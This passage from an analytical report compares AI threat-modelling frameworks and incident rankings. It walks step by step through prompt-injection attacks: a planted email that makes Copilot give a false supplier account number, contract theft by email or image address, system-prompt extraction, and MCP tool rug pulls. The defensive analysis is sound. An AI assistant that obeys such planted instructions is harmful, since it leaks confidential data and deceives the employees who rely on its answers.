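| B | Goal 1; the assistant can open contract files | 2. The contracts are in the prompt |
| C | Goal 2; the mail tool can write to any address; nobody approves outgoing mail | 3. The contracts leave by email |
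| D | Goal 2; the chat window loads images from any address | 4. The contracts leave inside an image address |

ATAG starts each path with a rule that an outsider can trigger directly, which here is only A. It then adds the rule that the latest goal makes possible, copying the path if there is more than one such rule. A path is complete when its last goal makes no further rules possible. The assistant has two paths, A-B-C and A-B-D.

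ATAG also gives each path a risk score. It scores a weakness in a model by the attack's success rate in published tests. A goal's score is the product of the scores of a rule's conditions and the rule's own score. If several rules lead to the same goal, ATAG uses the highest-scoring rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the model obeys planted text half the time and fetches the contracts in 80 percent of those cases. It then follows an order to email them 90 percent of the time, or an order to write them into an image address 50 percent of the time. If every rule's own score is 1, the mail path scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the image path scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20.

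If the company requires an employee to approve outgoing mail, one of rule C's conditions is no longer met and the mail path disappears. The image path stays open until the developer turns off image loading. Both repairs work without making the model harder to fool, and the graph shows that the company needs both. If the assistant doesn't need the contract files, removing its access to them would close both paths.

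The scores are much less reliable than the paths. Multiplying treats the steps as independent, but a model that has accepted one planted instruction will probably accept the next, so the product may be too low. ATAG's database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. A single published rate may mean little, as CAISI's tests with stronger attacks showed. ATAG also scores each agent by its number of connections, which would underrate an agent with few connections but access to every contract.

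Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on a trip planner and an email responder. In the email case, the attacker first sends a message that gets one agent to reveal its system prompt in the reply. A second message, disguised as an urgent work request, gets another agent to search the inbox for "Confidential" and mail back what it finds. The graph contained every step of both attacks. However, the researchers had written the rules with those attacks in mind, so the result shows that ATAG can represent a known attack, but not whether it would find a new one.

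The graph also does not show time, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate how long the company has to find a planted email. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same route from planted content through the model to a tool, and notes that the injection may come hours or days before the event that triggers it.

### Three methods on one company's email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested methods of this kind on a working system from a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports tailored to each client. Their diagram of the system had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. They analysed the four processes that use generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them. These processes handle attachments, emails, customer records and reports.

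A literature search in June 2025 found 337 candidate papers, of which eight passed screening. From these the team chose three methods, all published in 2024. AIaaS (AI-as-a-Service) groups a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each. ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) starts from those three targets. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) introduced ThreatFinderAI, a software tool in which users add assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to a diagram. The tool takes threats from two public catalogues, ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange.

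The researchers applied all three themselves and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications:

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply Chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
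| Improper Output Handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive Agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System Prompt Leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded Consumption | Found | Found | Found |

Five of the nine applicable categories were missed by every method. The most striking gap is in the first row, where the method built on STRIDE missed prompt injection in a system designed to read strangers' emails. The misses on output handling and supply chain are also awkward for the design-based approach, because the analysts had the evidence in front of them. The diagram showed the reports going out to customers, and the company rented its language model from Microsoft's cloud, but the methods had no entry that would have led the analysts to identify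 either as a threat.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven questions, including those on usefulness against AI threats and the effort of regular use. One developer said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers asked for templates, short training sessions and a link to their ticketing system.

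A study of one system by one research team can't establish how often these methods miss supply chain threats in general. The researchers also matched threats to OWASP categories themselves and left a category blank when in doubt, which may have hidden some partial successes. The developers judged a report rather than the experience of using the methods. Design-based analysis is supposed to find weaknesses peculiar to a company's own design, but the scoring gave no credit for these unless they fitted one of OWASP's ten categories.

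### What the analyst has to know

Critics usually object that design-based methods find only the threats an analyst already knows to look for. *ThreatForest* (2026) observes that STRIDE and attack trees (which break an attacker's goal into smaller ones) both assume that a security expert models each system by hand. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts using STRIDE took a long time and still missed threats. Microsoft sensibly advises inviting people of varied backgrounds, including product owners and testers, but a small company may have nobody who has heard of attacks such as tool description poisoning.

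Defenders of the approach reply that a catalogue can supply the missing knowledge at each step. For example, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has the analyst check every layer against OWASP's agentic threats in the sixth of ten phases. The analyst then looks for the catalogue's threats in the parts of the system that the diagram shows.

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this reply. They gave two tools the design of VulnBank, a practice banking application with 63 deliberate flaws, ten of them in its AI customer support. Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool covered 35 flaws but none of the AI ones. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, uses a language model that draws on stored frameworks, including ATLAS and OWASP's lists. It covered 46 flaws from the diagram alone and 58 when they added project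 documents and merged two sets of results. Its best runs found all ten AI flaws.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the catalogues, because ThreMoLIA also has GPT-5, which may know about prompt injection without them. Adamov and colleagues also didn't count false alarms, and this omission favours a tool that produces many suggestions. Ten out of ten against none is still a large difference, but a STRIDE tool with no AI entries could hardly have done better.

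More prompts also mean more work. A security blogger reports in Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* that Microsoft's tool generated 96 threats for one system. He valued it for raising issues he might not have thought of, but found the list repetitive and "a bit of an overload". The email system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 46 elements, so checking each against all six STRIDE categories would mean 276 questions. The second hour of Microsoft's meeting would allow about 13 seconds for each. A small team would do better to start with the flows that carry outsiders' text and follow them to the tools.

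## One attack described in each framework

In August 2024, researchers from Zenity used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot mislead an employee. When the employee asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave an account number the researchers had chosen. The attack needed only one flow of outside text, from the inbox to the search index. Microsoft said it was investigating and improving its protections.

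MITRE added the attack to ATLAS in March 2025 as the case study "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". The damage depends on a planted email, a search index, a false answer and a person who believes it. The frameworks focus on different parts of this chain, which makes the attack useful for comparing them.

### Fourteen steps in ATLAS

The employee did not have to open the email for the attack to work. One part of it looked like the answer to a question about the supplier's bank details, so a search for those details would find the email. Another part was a prompt injection, which contained instructions for Copilot to use only this email and to cite it in a way that made the answer look trustworthy.

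MITRE divides the attack into 14 steps and assigns each a tactic and a technique:

| Step | What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers learned that Copilot indexes all received email, opened or not. | Reconnaissance | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
| 2 | They used Copilot to develop the attack and carry it out. | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service |
| 3 | They probed Copilot to find the markers that separate the parts of its prompt. | Discovery | Special Character Sets |
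| 4 | They probed it for the names of its functions, including company search. | Discovery | System Instruction Keywords |
| 5 | They wrote text that particular searches would retrieve. | Resource Development | Retrieval Content Crafting |
| 6 | They refined the malicious instructions by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot. | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting |
| 7 | They emailed the text to a user at the victim organisation. | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
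| 8 | They disguised the malicious part so that the recipient would not notice it. | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| 9 | The email stayed in the index, ready for any search that retrieved it. | Persistence | RAG Poisoning |
| 10 | The model took the planted text for an extract from a real document. | Defense Evasion | False RAG Entry Injection |
| 11 | The user searched, and the model followed the planted instructions. | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
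| 12 | The instructions made Copilot ignore every search result except the email. | Privilege Escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| 13 | The instructions changed the citation so that the user would trust the answer. | Defense Evasion | Citations |
| 14 | A user who paid the false account would lose money. | Impact | Financial Harm |

The last step is hypothetical. MITRE labels the case an exercise and describes only what would happen if the victim made the transfer. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes the victim as sending the money, so an analyst who read only that account might record the case as a real theft.

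The sequence shows where the company could have stopped the attack. It could have seen little or nothing of the first six steps because the researchers developed the attack on their own copy of Copilot. After those steps, it could have kept outside email out of answers about payments, shown the user the actual source of an answer, or required staff to phone the supplier on a number they already had before paying a new account. Zenity Labs likewise argues for dividing an attack into techniques because each step may need its own control.

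Some of the assignments are debatable. In step 12 the attacker gained no new permission and only narrowed the results Copilot used, so Privilege Escalation is a poor fit. MITRE still writes that the researchers "compromised" the search plugin, probably because the technique used to be called LLM Plugin Compromise. Step 6 could belong to AI Attack Staging, the tactic for tailoring an attack to its target. Step 11 fits both the Indirect and Triggered forms of prompt injection, since the user's search sets it off.

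MITRE has apparently also changed the mapping of step 7. Judging by its number, the technique listed for that step is several months newer than the case study.

ATLAS has an advantage in this comparison because, according to Zenity Labs, Zenity and MITRE used details of the attack to develop several of its techniques. Zenity Labs counts eight new techniques and four new sub-techniques from the collaboration, and nine of the 14 steps use them. A company that classified the same attack in February 2025 would have had no specific entry for any of those nine steps, so the case doesn't show how well ATLAS describes an attack that wasn't used to extend it.

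### The same attack in the other frameworks

The mappings to the other frameworks are the author's own readings of the published definitions, and another analyst could defend different choices.

At least four entries on OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications apply to this attack. Prompt Injection covers the planted instructions, and Invicti reports that the entry now includes injections that persist in memory or a document index. Misinformation covers the false account number, Hidden Context Exposure covers the probing in steps 3 and 4, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers the poisoned index. OWASP ranks Prompt Injection first and Misinformation seventh, but a company that pays many suppliers might reasonably care more about the false answer than about how the attacker produced it.

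On OWASP's agentic list, the attack involves Agent Goal Hijack, Memory and Context Poisoning, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. The third is the most useful here because it draws attention to the person making the payment. A phone call to the supplier would prevent the loss even if Copilot remained just as vulnerable.

In NIST's taxonomy the attack is an integrity violation during deployment. The attacker has query access to a copy of the product, and he has resource control because he can put an email where the model will read it. Researchers at Aim Security found a similar attack, EchoLeak, in 2025. According to MITRE, it also began with an email to a Copilot user, but it made Copilot collect confidential data and send it to web addresses that the attacker controlled. NIST would call EchoLeak a privacy compromise, whereas OWASP's list puts both attacks under Prompt Injection. NIST's distinction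 is useful because blocking requests to unknown addresses stops that kind of leak but not a false account number.

Cisco's framework requires a choice of objective. Goal Hijacking is a natural choice because it includes prompt injection techniques. Changing Copilot's answer also fits Communication Compromise, which covers attacks that mainly aim to intercept, alter or impersonate communications between an AI system and its users. Neither objective describes the attacker's actual goal, which is money. If Goal Hijacking is the objective, the technique is indirect prompt injection and the procedure is the email.

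Under STRIDE, the attacker tampers with the index and spoofs an extract from a real document. The attack is arguably also elevation of privilege, since someone without an account decides what Copilot tells an employee. An analyst can mark the flow from the mailbox to the index on a data flow diagram. By asking who can write to the index, the analyst might discover before any attack that anyone who knows an employee's email address can do so.

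MAESTRO's seven layers show the attack's path through the system. The email poisons the index in layer 2, the software in layer 3 puts the email into the prompt, the model in layer 1 follows its instructions, and the employee in layer 7 believes the answer. The layers don't cover the researchers' preparation because it took place outside the company's system.

| Framework | The Copilot attack | Mapping | Keeps | Loses |
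|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 14 steps under ten tactics | MITRE's | Sequence, the intent behind each step | Severity, root cause |
| OWASP, language-model applications | Prompt Injection, Misinformation, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Author's | Part of the root cause, a general ranking | Sequence, intent, exact location |
| OWASP, agents | Agent Goal Hijack, Memory and Context Poisoning, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Author's | Part of the root cause, the user's misplaced trust | Sequence, intent, exact location |
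| NIST | Integrity violation during deployment, through resource control | Author's | The property violated, the attacker's access | Sequence, severity, the financial motive |
| Cisco | Goal Hijacking, by indirect prompt injection | Author's | A broad objective, the method | Sequence, severity, location |
| STRIDE | Tampering, spoofing, elevation of privilege | Author's | The properties violated, location if there is a diagram | Sequence, severity, intent |
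| MAESTRO | Layers 2, 3, 1 and 7 | Author's | Location, the path between layers, severity if the company rates it | Preparation, intent |

A company could combine several rows in its incident records, using the ATLAS steps for the sequence, NIST's objective for the effect and the MAESTRO layers for the location. It has to rate the severity itself, because the possible loss depends on how much it pays suppliers and who checks the payments. None of the seven frameworks fully describes the root cause, which is that Copilot lets a stranger's email serve as a source of both facts and instructions.

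### Crosswalks

Classifying every incident in several frameworks is slow, and an auditor may want the result in yet another. A crosswalk is a table that maps the entries of one framework to those of another, so a company can look up the equivalent entry.

OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications has one as an appendix. In the 2025 edition, each risk had its own links to other frameworks. According to Invicti, OWASP replaced the links with a single table that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. They contain different kinds of entry:

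| Main content | Frameworks in the appendix |
|---|---|
| Attack techniques | MITRE ATLAS, MITRE ATT&CK |
| Weaknesses | MITRE CWE |
| Risks | OWASP's agentic list, OWASP GenAI Data Security, NIST AI 600-1 |
| Management practices and controls | NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix |
| Severity scores | OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System |

"Maps to" therefore means something different in each row. For a risk such as prompt injection, an ATLAS technique is a way of carrying it out, a CWE weakness is a reason it succeeds, a control makes it less likely or less harmful, and a scoring system measures how severe it is. The appendix leaves out STRIDE, MAESTRO, Cisco's framework and NIST's taxonomy of attacks, so a company that uses one of those must do its own mapping.

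The appendix also names the exact version of each framework it uses, which matters because OWASP renumbers its risks. Shen and colleagues use LLM03 to mean Supply Chain, but on the 2026 list LLM03 is Excessive Agency. Naming versions prevents such mix-ups, but the table can still go out of date. ATLAS changes every month, so a mapping made in August may lack the best entry by September.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, an open-source resource published on 1 September 2026, is much larger. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and frameworks from NIST and the standards body ISO. OWASP suggests using it to find which controls address a risk and where a company has gaps.

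Mapping each of the 25 frameworks to OWASP's 51 vulnerabilities takes 25 tables, whereas mapping the frameworks directly to each other would take 300 (25 × 24 ÷ 2). Those 25 tables still involve considering 1,275 combinations of vulnerability and framework, and a new release of any one framework means checking 51 of them again.

The crosswalk also doesn't establish that an ISO control satisfies an article of the AI Act when both map to the same OWASP vulnerability, because the control and the article may concern different parts of it. A company that already has the control could miss this if it chains the two mappings together.

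### What a chain of mappings loses

Most mappings mean only that two entries overlap, not that they are equivalent, so a chain of mappings can link entries that don't overlap. For example, prompt injection overlaps with data theft, and data theft overlaps with the use of stolen passwords, but someone who logs in with a stolen password may never have sent a prompt.

A threat can quickly lose specificity when it is mapped from one framework to another. In *MCP-38*, Shen and colleagues map their 38 threats to the entries on OWASP's two lists. Indirect prompt injection, MCP-20, appears under two entries on the 2025 list for language-model applications and two on the agentic list. Each of these four entries also covers other threats. Together, the first two cover seven threats, including MCP-20, and the agentic entries bring the total to nine, almost a quarter of the taxonomy.

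One of the nine is MCP-09, traditional web vulnerabilities, which covers attacks that trick a server into sending requests to a company's internal systems. Shen and colleagues recommend blocking requests to private network addresses, which helps against that attack but not against a planted email.

Their STRIDE mapping can also put the same attack in different categories, depending on which threat an analyst chooses. Suppose the bank-details email reaches an assistant through an MCP mail tool. If an analyst classifies it as MCP-20, the only STRIDE category listed is information disclosure. Yet the attacker in the Copilot case obtained none of the victim's confidential information, and the harm came from false data. Another analyst might choose MCP-12, poisoned resource content, which also covers instructions hidden in a document that the model reads and is mapped to tampering. One team would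 then look for a leak and the other for altered data.

Shen and colleagues probably chose information disclosure because their main example of indirect injection is the theft of private files through GitHub. A crosswalk reflects the typical case its creators had in mind, which may differ from the user's. It helps an analyst find candidate entries, but the analyst should check each one against the incident before relying on it.

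### How finely to divide attacks

Suppose a developer reviews a calculator tool and approves it. Six months later, someone takes over its maintainer's account and edits the tool's description to include instructions for stealing cloud credentials. The developer never sees the change, because MCP clients don't alert users to it. Shen and colleagues list this threat as MCP-16, Rug Pull, and argue that it shows OWASP's agentic list is too coarse, because the threat falls into several of the list's categories without precisely matching any one of them.

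Several categories do seem to apply. The tool is a compromised component, its new description could hijack the agent's goal, and the stolen credentials allow abuse of the victim's identity. However, Shen and colleagues list MCP-16 under only one agentic category in their crosswalk, supply chain vulnerabilities, and then count it among the threats with no OWASP analogue in the discussion that follows. The paper therefore gives the threat several matches, one match and none. These answers are defensible if "match" means, respectively, any category the attack touches, the category of its cause, or an entry that describes the same thing.

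The better argument for giving the rug pull a separate entry is that it needs its own defence. Shen and colleagues merge threats that share a root cause and an attack surface, and split those that work differently or need different remedies. Reviewing a tool before installation does not protect against later changes, so they recommend that the client store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved definition and ask for approval again if the definition changes.

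By that rule, MCP-16 is still too broad. It covers both a changed description and a server whose code changes while its interface stays the same. A hash of the definition detects only the first. MITRE has a real case that seems closer to the second. Someone published an MCP server under the name of the email service Postmark and kept it harmless until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. He then released a version that secretly copied him on every email sent through the tool. If he didn't change the tool's definition, the stored hash would still have matched. Staying on the old version would have protected users, because the attack affected only those who upgraded.

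A taxonomy can reasonably stop subdividing an attack once defenders would respond to the cases in the same way or couldn't tell them apart. An investigator can compare a tool's current description with a saved copy, but if the tool runs on someone else's server, she may be unable to see whether its code has changed. If the taxonomy had separate entries for two kinds of hidden code change, she would then have no evidence for choosing between them.

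More specific entries also contain fewer incidents each, which makes trends harder to see. ATLAS and Cisco's framework partly solve this with sub-techniques, since an analyst can record each incident under a sub-technique and count incidents by the broader technique.

Dividing a framework into narrower entries won't give every incident a single label. Shen and colleagues complain that no existing framework describes the GitHub incident in a single entry, but they use it as an example under at least three of their own entries: chaining of tools, indirect prompt injection, and exfiltration through tool output. All three are correct, because the incident had several parts. A company that totals incidents by entry will count this one three times unless it also gives the incident its own identifier.

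### Would two analysts agree?

Two companies can pool or compare their incident counts only if their analysts would classify a given incident the same way. Researchers would measure this by having several analysts classify the same incident reports separately, then comparing the results.

Any measure of agreement between analysts would also have to allow for chance. Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents into prompt injection and misinformation, and each puts 60 in the first group and 40 in the second. They would agree on about 52 by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). If they actually agree on 70, their Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, is (70 − 52) ÷ (100 − 52), or about 0.38. That would be a weak basis for comparing two companies' counts.

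The ATLAS case studies give some indirect evidence, because MITRE has classified several similar attacks. In two of them, one on Google Bard and one on ChatGPT, a researcher shared a Google Doc containing malicious instructions with the victim, and the assistant followed the instructions when the victim asked about something in the document. MITRE classifies sharing the document as Initial Access in both cases. It adds a Persistence step for ChatGPT because the instructions remain in the document and can affect later conversations. The Bard case has no Persistence step, although the instructions could remain in that document just as easily.

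The ChatGPT researcher was trying to plant lasting memories, which may explain why the write-up focuses more on persistence. That is reasonable in an account of one attack, but using the case studies to count how often attackers of AI assistants achieve persistence would partly measure what the writers chose to emphasise.

The same uncertainty affects larger collections. Invicti reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list but had enough detail to classify only 6,639 of them. If OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten and misinformation would have been near the top. OWASP attributes this to companies defending well against prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

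Classification may also have contributed. If an assistant gives an employee a false account number, the public report will describe misinformation unless an investigator finds the planted email and calls it prompt injection. OWASP could estimate this effect by having a second team classify a sample of the incidents without seeing the first team's labels, and by marking the reports in which nobody established why the model gave a false answer.

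## Should a framework include attacks nobody has yet carried out?

ATT&CK mostly records methods that intruders have already used, whereas Zenity's matrix began with its researchers' own attacks. This difference matters most for attacks that work in a laboratory but have no known victims.

The case for waiting is that defenders have little time and attackers have many options. A thief who wants the contract files has no reason to poison the assistant's training data if an employee's stolen password would get them the same day. Researchers, however, earn recognition for new attacks whether or not a criminal would find them worth the trouble. If a framework's editors accept everything researchers publish, a small security team may spend its year preparing for ingenious attacks that nobody carries out.

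The case for including such attacks is that a framework limited to past attacks is always late. Someone has to carry out the attack, the victim has to notice and disclose it, and an editor has to write the entry. Companies attacked in the meantime get no warning. Early design choices are also hard to reverse. For example, once staff depend on an assistant that both reads strangers' emails and sends replies, the company will struggle to separate the two functions.

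Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, tells ReversingLabs that the risks in the first version were purely theoretical at the time. Attackers have since used prompt injection in real incidents, as the list anticipated. But Wilson says the community also thought developers could largely avoid prompt injection with enough care, as they can SQL injection, and this proved false.

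### Three grades of evidence in ATLAS

MITRE compromises by listing attacks whether or not anyone has carried them out, and labelling the evidence for each. It introduced three maturity levels in September 2025. The examples below come from the July 2026 data.

| Level | Evidence required | Example | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting. | Technical Blogs | Reads the target's blog posts to learn how it uses AI |
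| Demonstrated | The technique has worked in a red team exercise (an attack staged to test defences) or a demonstration on a realistic system. | Pre-Print Repositories | Reads research papers that have not yet gone through peer review |
| Realized | A threat actor has used the technique in a real incident. | Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Collects public models, data or settings that the target may also use |

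ATLAS calls a technique "feasible" only if it has worked in research, and it has no level for attacks that somebody has only imagined. It therefore includes attacks that no criminal has carried out, as long as someone else has.

The examples also show that the levels reflect how well a technique is documented more than how dangerous it is. Reading a company's blog takes no skill, and attackers almost certainly do it, but MITRE rates it one level below reading preprints, presumably because no exercise or incident report mentions it. Victims have nothing to report when a criminal reads their blog. The Feasible label can therefore mean either that nobody has used a technique outside research or that nobody could tell if they had, and a team that filters out everything below Realized excludes both kinds of technique.

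A technique and its sub-techniques can have different maturity levels. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated. An analyst who checked only the technique might conclude that criminals had collected datasets for an attack, when MITRE claims no such case. Search Open Technical Databases is Demonstrated, although two of its three sub-techniques are only Feasible. Leaving the sub-techniques in these two families out of a count by level would make the attacks in ATLAS look more mature.

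Under these definitions, a technique's level can rise but never fall. A single real incident makes it Realized, and it stays Realized even if every supplier later fixes the vulnerability. A company needs incident counts to find out how common an attack is.

### OWASP's vote and its incident record

OWASP based earlier editions of its list on practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026, it added incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to Wilson in ReversingLabs, the project built classifiers to process the 7,714 records, 86 percent of which had enough detail to sort. He says this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

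OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. According to Help Net Security, the project leads did this so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn the judgment of people who do the work. The two measures agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They disagreed most on misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom despite its high incident count. Voters ranked prompt injection first, although its incident count was low.

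To illustrate such a weighting with invented scores, suppose each risk gets a vote score and an incident score, both between 0 and 1, and its total is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents. The last column shows the total with equal weights.

| Risk (invented scores) | Vote | Incidents | OWASP's weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.55 |
| Misinformation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.55 |
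| A third risk | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With OWASP's weights, prompt injection stays far ahead, and misinformation overtakes a risk with twice its vote score. With equal weights, prompt injection and misinformation tie, and giving incidents more weight than the vote would put misinformation first.

Under this formula, incidents can add at most 0.25 to a risk's total. Vote scores are weighted by 0.75, so if two risks' vote scores differ by more than a third, incidents cannot reverse their order (0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25). In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Wilson says the new method tests the community's expertise against real incidents. If the real scores resemble these, incidents could rearrange the lower part of the list but could not have removed prompt injection from the top, so "testing" is too strong a word for that entry.

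One good reason to give the vote so much weight is that practitioners see attacks that never become public, and their votes can reflect them. But they may also vote for prompt injection because it topped the previous editions. Advait Patel of DockSec told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. The incident ranking alone is therefore more useful to a company that wants to know only what has gone wrong elsewhere.

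### The "defense effect" and its rivals

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to good defences and calls this the "defense effect". This is plausible because, if a company's assistant can't send email without an employee's approval, a planted instruction may fool the model without causing a theft to report.

Wilson's other remarks fit this explanation less well. He says prompt injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, which should mean that more attacks succeed. He could still be right on both points if the effective defences are outside the model, such as limits on what a compromised assistant can access. But Invicti, which accepts OWASP's explanation, also describes injection through images, audio and video as "mostly undefended", so strong defences can't explain a shortage of incidents of that kind. Companies presumably work hard to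 stop leaks of sensitive information too, but leaks are about as prominent in the record as in the vote.

OWASP says the count is low because the defences are working, but if the count were high, it could still justify prompt injection's rank by saying that the attack is common. No count could therefore be evidence against the rank. To make its claim testable, OWASP would have to rule out at least four other explanations for the low count.

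One explanation is under-reporting. A company that finds a planted email may repair its assistant and tell nobody. This explains the ranking only if victims report prompt injection less often than other failures, which they probably do. A customer who gets a false answer from a chatbot can publish it, but only someone with access to the mailbox or the logs can find the planted email. New reporting rules may not help soon. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's newest reporting deadline took effect on 11 September but is "aimed elsewhere".

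The choice of databases may also matter. CVE gives a vulnerability one identifier however many victims it has, so a thousand thefts through the same flaw could appear as one record. Companies also have little reason to disclose flaws in an assistant that only their own staff use. In *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, Jericho (2015) criticised a news report that had used such data in a similar way to claim that SQL injection vulnerabilities were at their highest level in three years. The figures came from the US National Vulnerability Database, which takes its records from CVE, and Jericho objected that CVE doesn't promise to cover every public disclosure. A change in the database's coverage can therefore change the count.

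Vulnerability databases contain little data on misinformation. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) points out that they don't track how often models hallucinate. OWASP's misinformation cases therefore probably came mostly from the AI-harm database, and the ranking depends on how many records OWASP took from each source.

Suppose 10 percent of the vulnerability records concern prompt injection and none concern misinformation, while 40 percent of the harm records concern misinformation and none concern prompt injection. If 80 percent of the collection came from vulnerability databases, each risk would account for 8 percent of all records. If half came from each source, misinformation would account for 20 percent and prompt injection for 5 percent, even though attackers' behaviour would be the same.

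Misclassification could also lower the count, even when a report mentions the planted email. If OWASP gave each record only one label, it may have labelled an injection that leaked files as sensitive information disclosure. Some of the 1,075 records that OWASP could not classify may have been injections too.

Finally, few criminals may be attempting prompt injection. Phishing and stolen passwords still work, and criminals who are good at them have little reason to learn a new method. This is the most awkward possibility for OWASP, because prompt injection would then be rare for a reason unrelated to defences.

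Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What the data should show | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many blocked attempts, and more successes where defences are weak | Companies that pool their logs of blocked and successful attacks |
| Victims don't report injections | A larger share of injections in confidential records than in public ones | Insurers and firms that investigate incidents |
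| The databases mainly collect other failures | Very different rankings from one database to another | OWASP, by ranking the incidents from each source separately |
| Classifiers record the result and miss the cause | More injections when investigators recheck cases using the original logs | OWASP and the affected companies |
| Few attackers try | Few attempts, even against undefended assistants | Researchers who set up decoy assistants |

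Several of these explanations could be true at once. The separate ranking is the easiest check, since OWASP already has the records. A decoy would take more work but would measure attempts directly. Researchers could give an assistant a mailbox, false documents and no defences, publish its address, and count the injections that arrive.

The answer would affect how the company spends its budget. If defences are keeping the count low, the company can expect more thefts if it cuts them. If few attackers are trying, it could move some of the money to checking the assistant's answers. Until someone collects the data, the company should favour measures useful in either case. For example, an employee who approves outgoing mail can stop a hijacked assistant from sending out the contracts and also catch a delivery date the model made up.

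### A second count, from November 2025

Huwyler built a taxonomy of nine threat domains to help companies estimate their financial losses from AI. To validate it, he classified 133 incidents reported in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms, between 30 May and 17 November 2025:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
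| The other six domains together | 9 | 7% |

Huwyler concludes that academics favour novel attacks, while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice. Misinformation was also prominent in OWASP's incident record, which fits the second finding. However, OWASP also used an AI-harm database, so the two collections may share incidents, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

His count can't settle the dispute over prompt injection because he groups it under Misuse with jailbreaks, deepfakes, disinformation campaigns and unapproved use of AI tools by staff. The paper doesn't break down the 81 cases, so prompt injection could account for most of them or none.

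The coding also depends on facts that public reports often lack. Huwyler defines unreliable outputs as false or illogical answers that arise without outside manipulation. To classify a false account number as an unreliable output, he would have to know that nobody had planted it. He reports no second coder or measure of agreement.

The paper is also inconsistent about its sample. The methods section describes 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025, with unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. The results section gives the six-month period and ranks misuse first, with few cases of bias. Huwyler attributes the low counts for bias and for drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes) to reporting bias, since companies often discover these failures internally and don't disclose them. This explanation is as plausible as OWASP's defense effect, but Huwyler does no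 more to test it than OWASP does to test its own.

According to the website Claw Times, OWASP's round-up of exploits from 1 January to 11 April 2026 covers eight major incidents and maps each one to both of OWASP's lists. A collection this small would let analysts investigate the causes of each incident properly, but eight incidents are far too few to rank ten risks.

Even a perfect count of incidents would leave out the size of the losses. Huwyler describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which estimates risk from the frequency and likely size of losses. He considers poisoning a high-impact, low-frequency threat, so an incident count will tend to rank it too low.

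Suppose, with invented figures, that the workplace assistant gives 200 harmful false answers a year at a cost of €100 each, or €20,000 in total. A poisoned model that leaked every contract would cost €5 million. Poisoning would have the higher expected annual loss if its annual probability were above 0.4 percent (€20,000 ÷ €5 million). The company can't learn from any incident database whether the probability is that high for its own assistant. It has to rely partly on expert judgment, and it will only ask experts about poisoning if the threat is on its list before the first incident.

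## What the frameworks cover and omit, as measured

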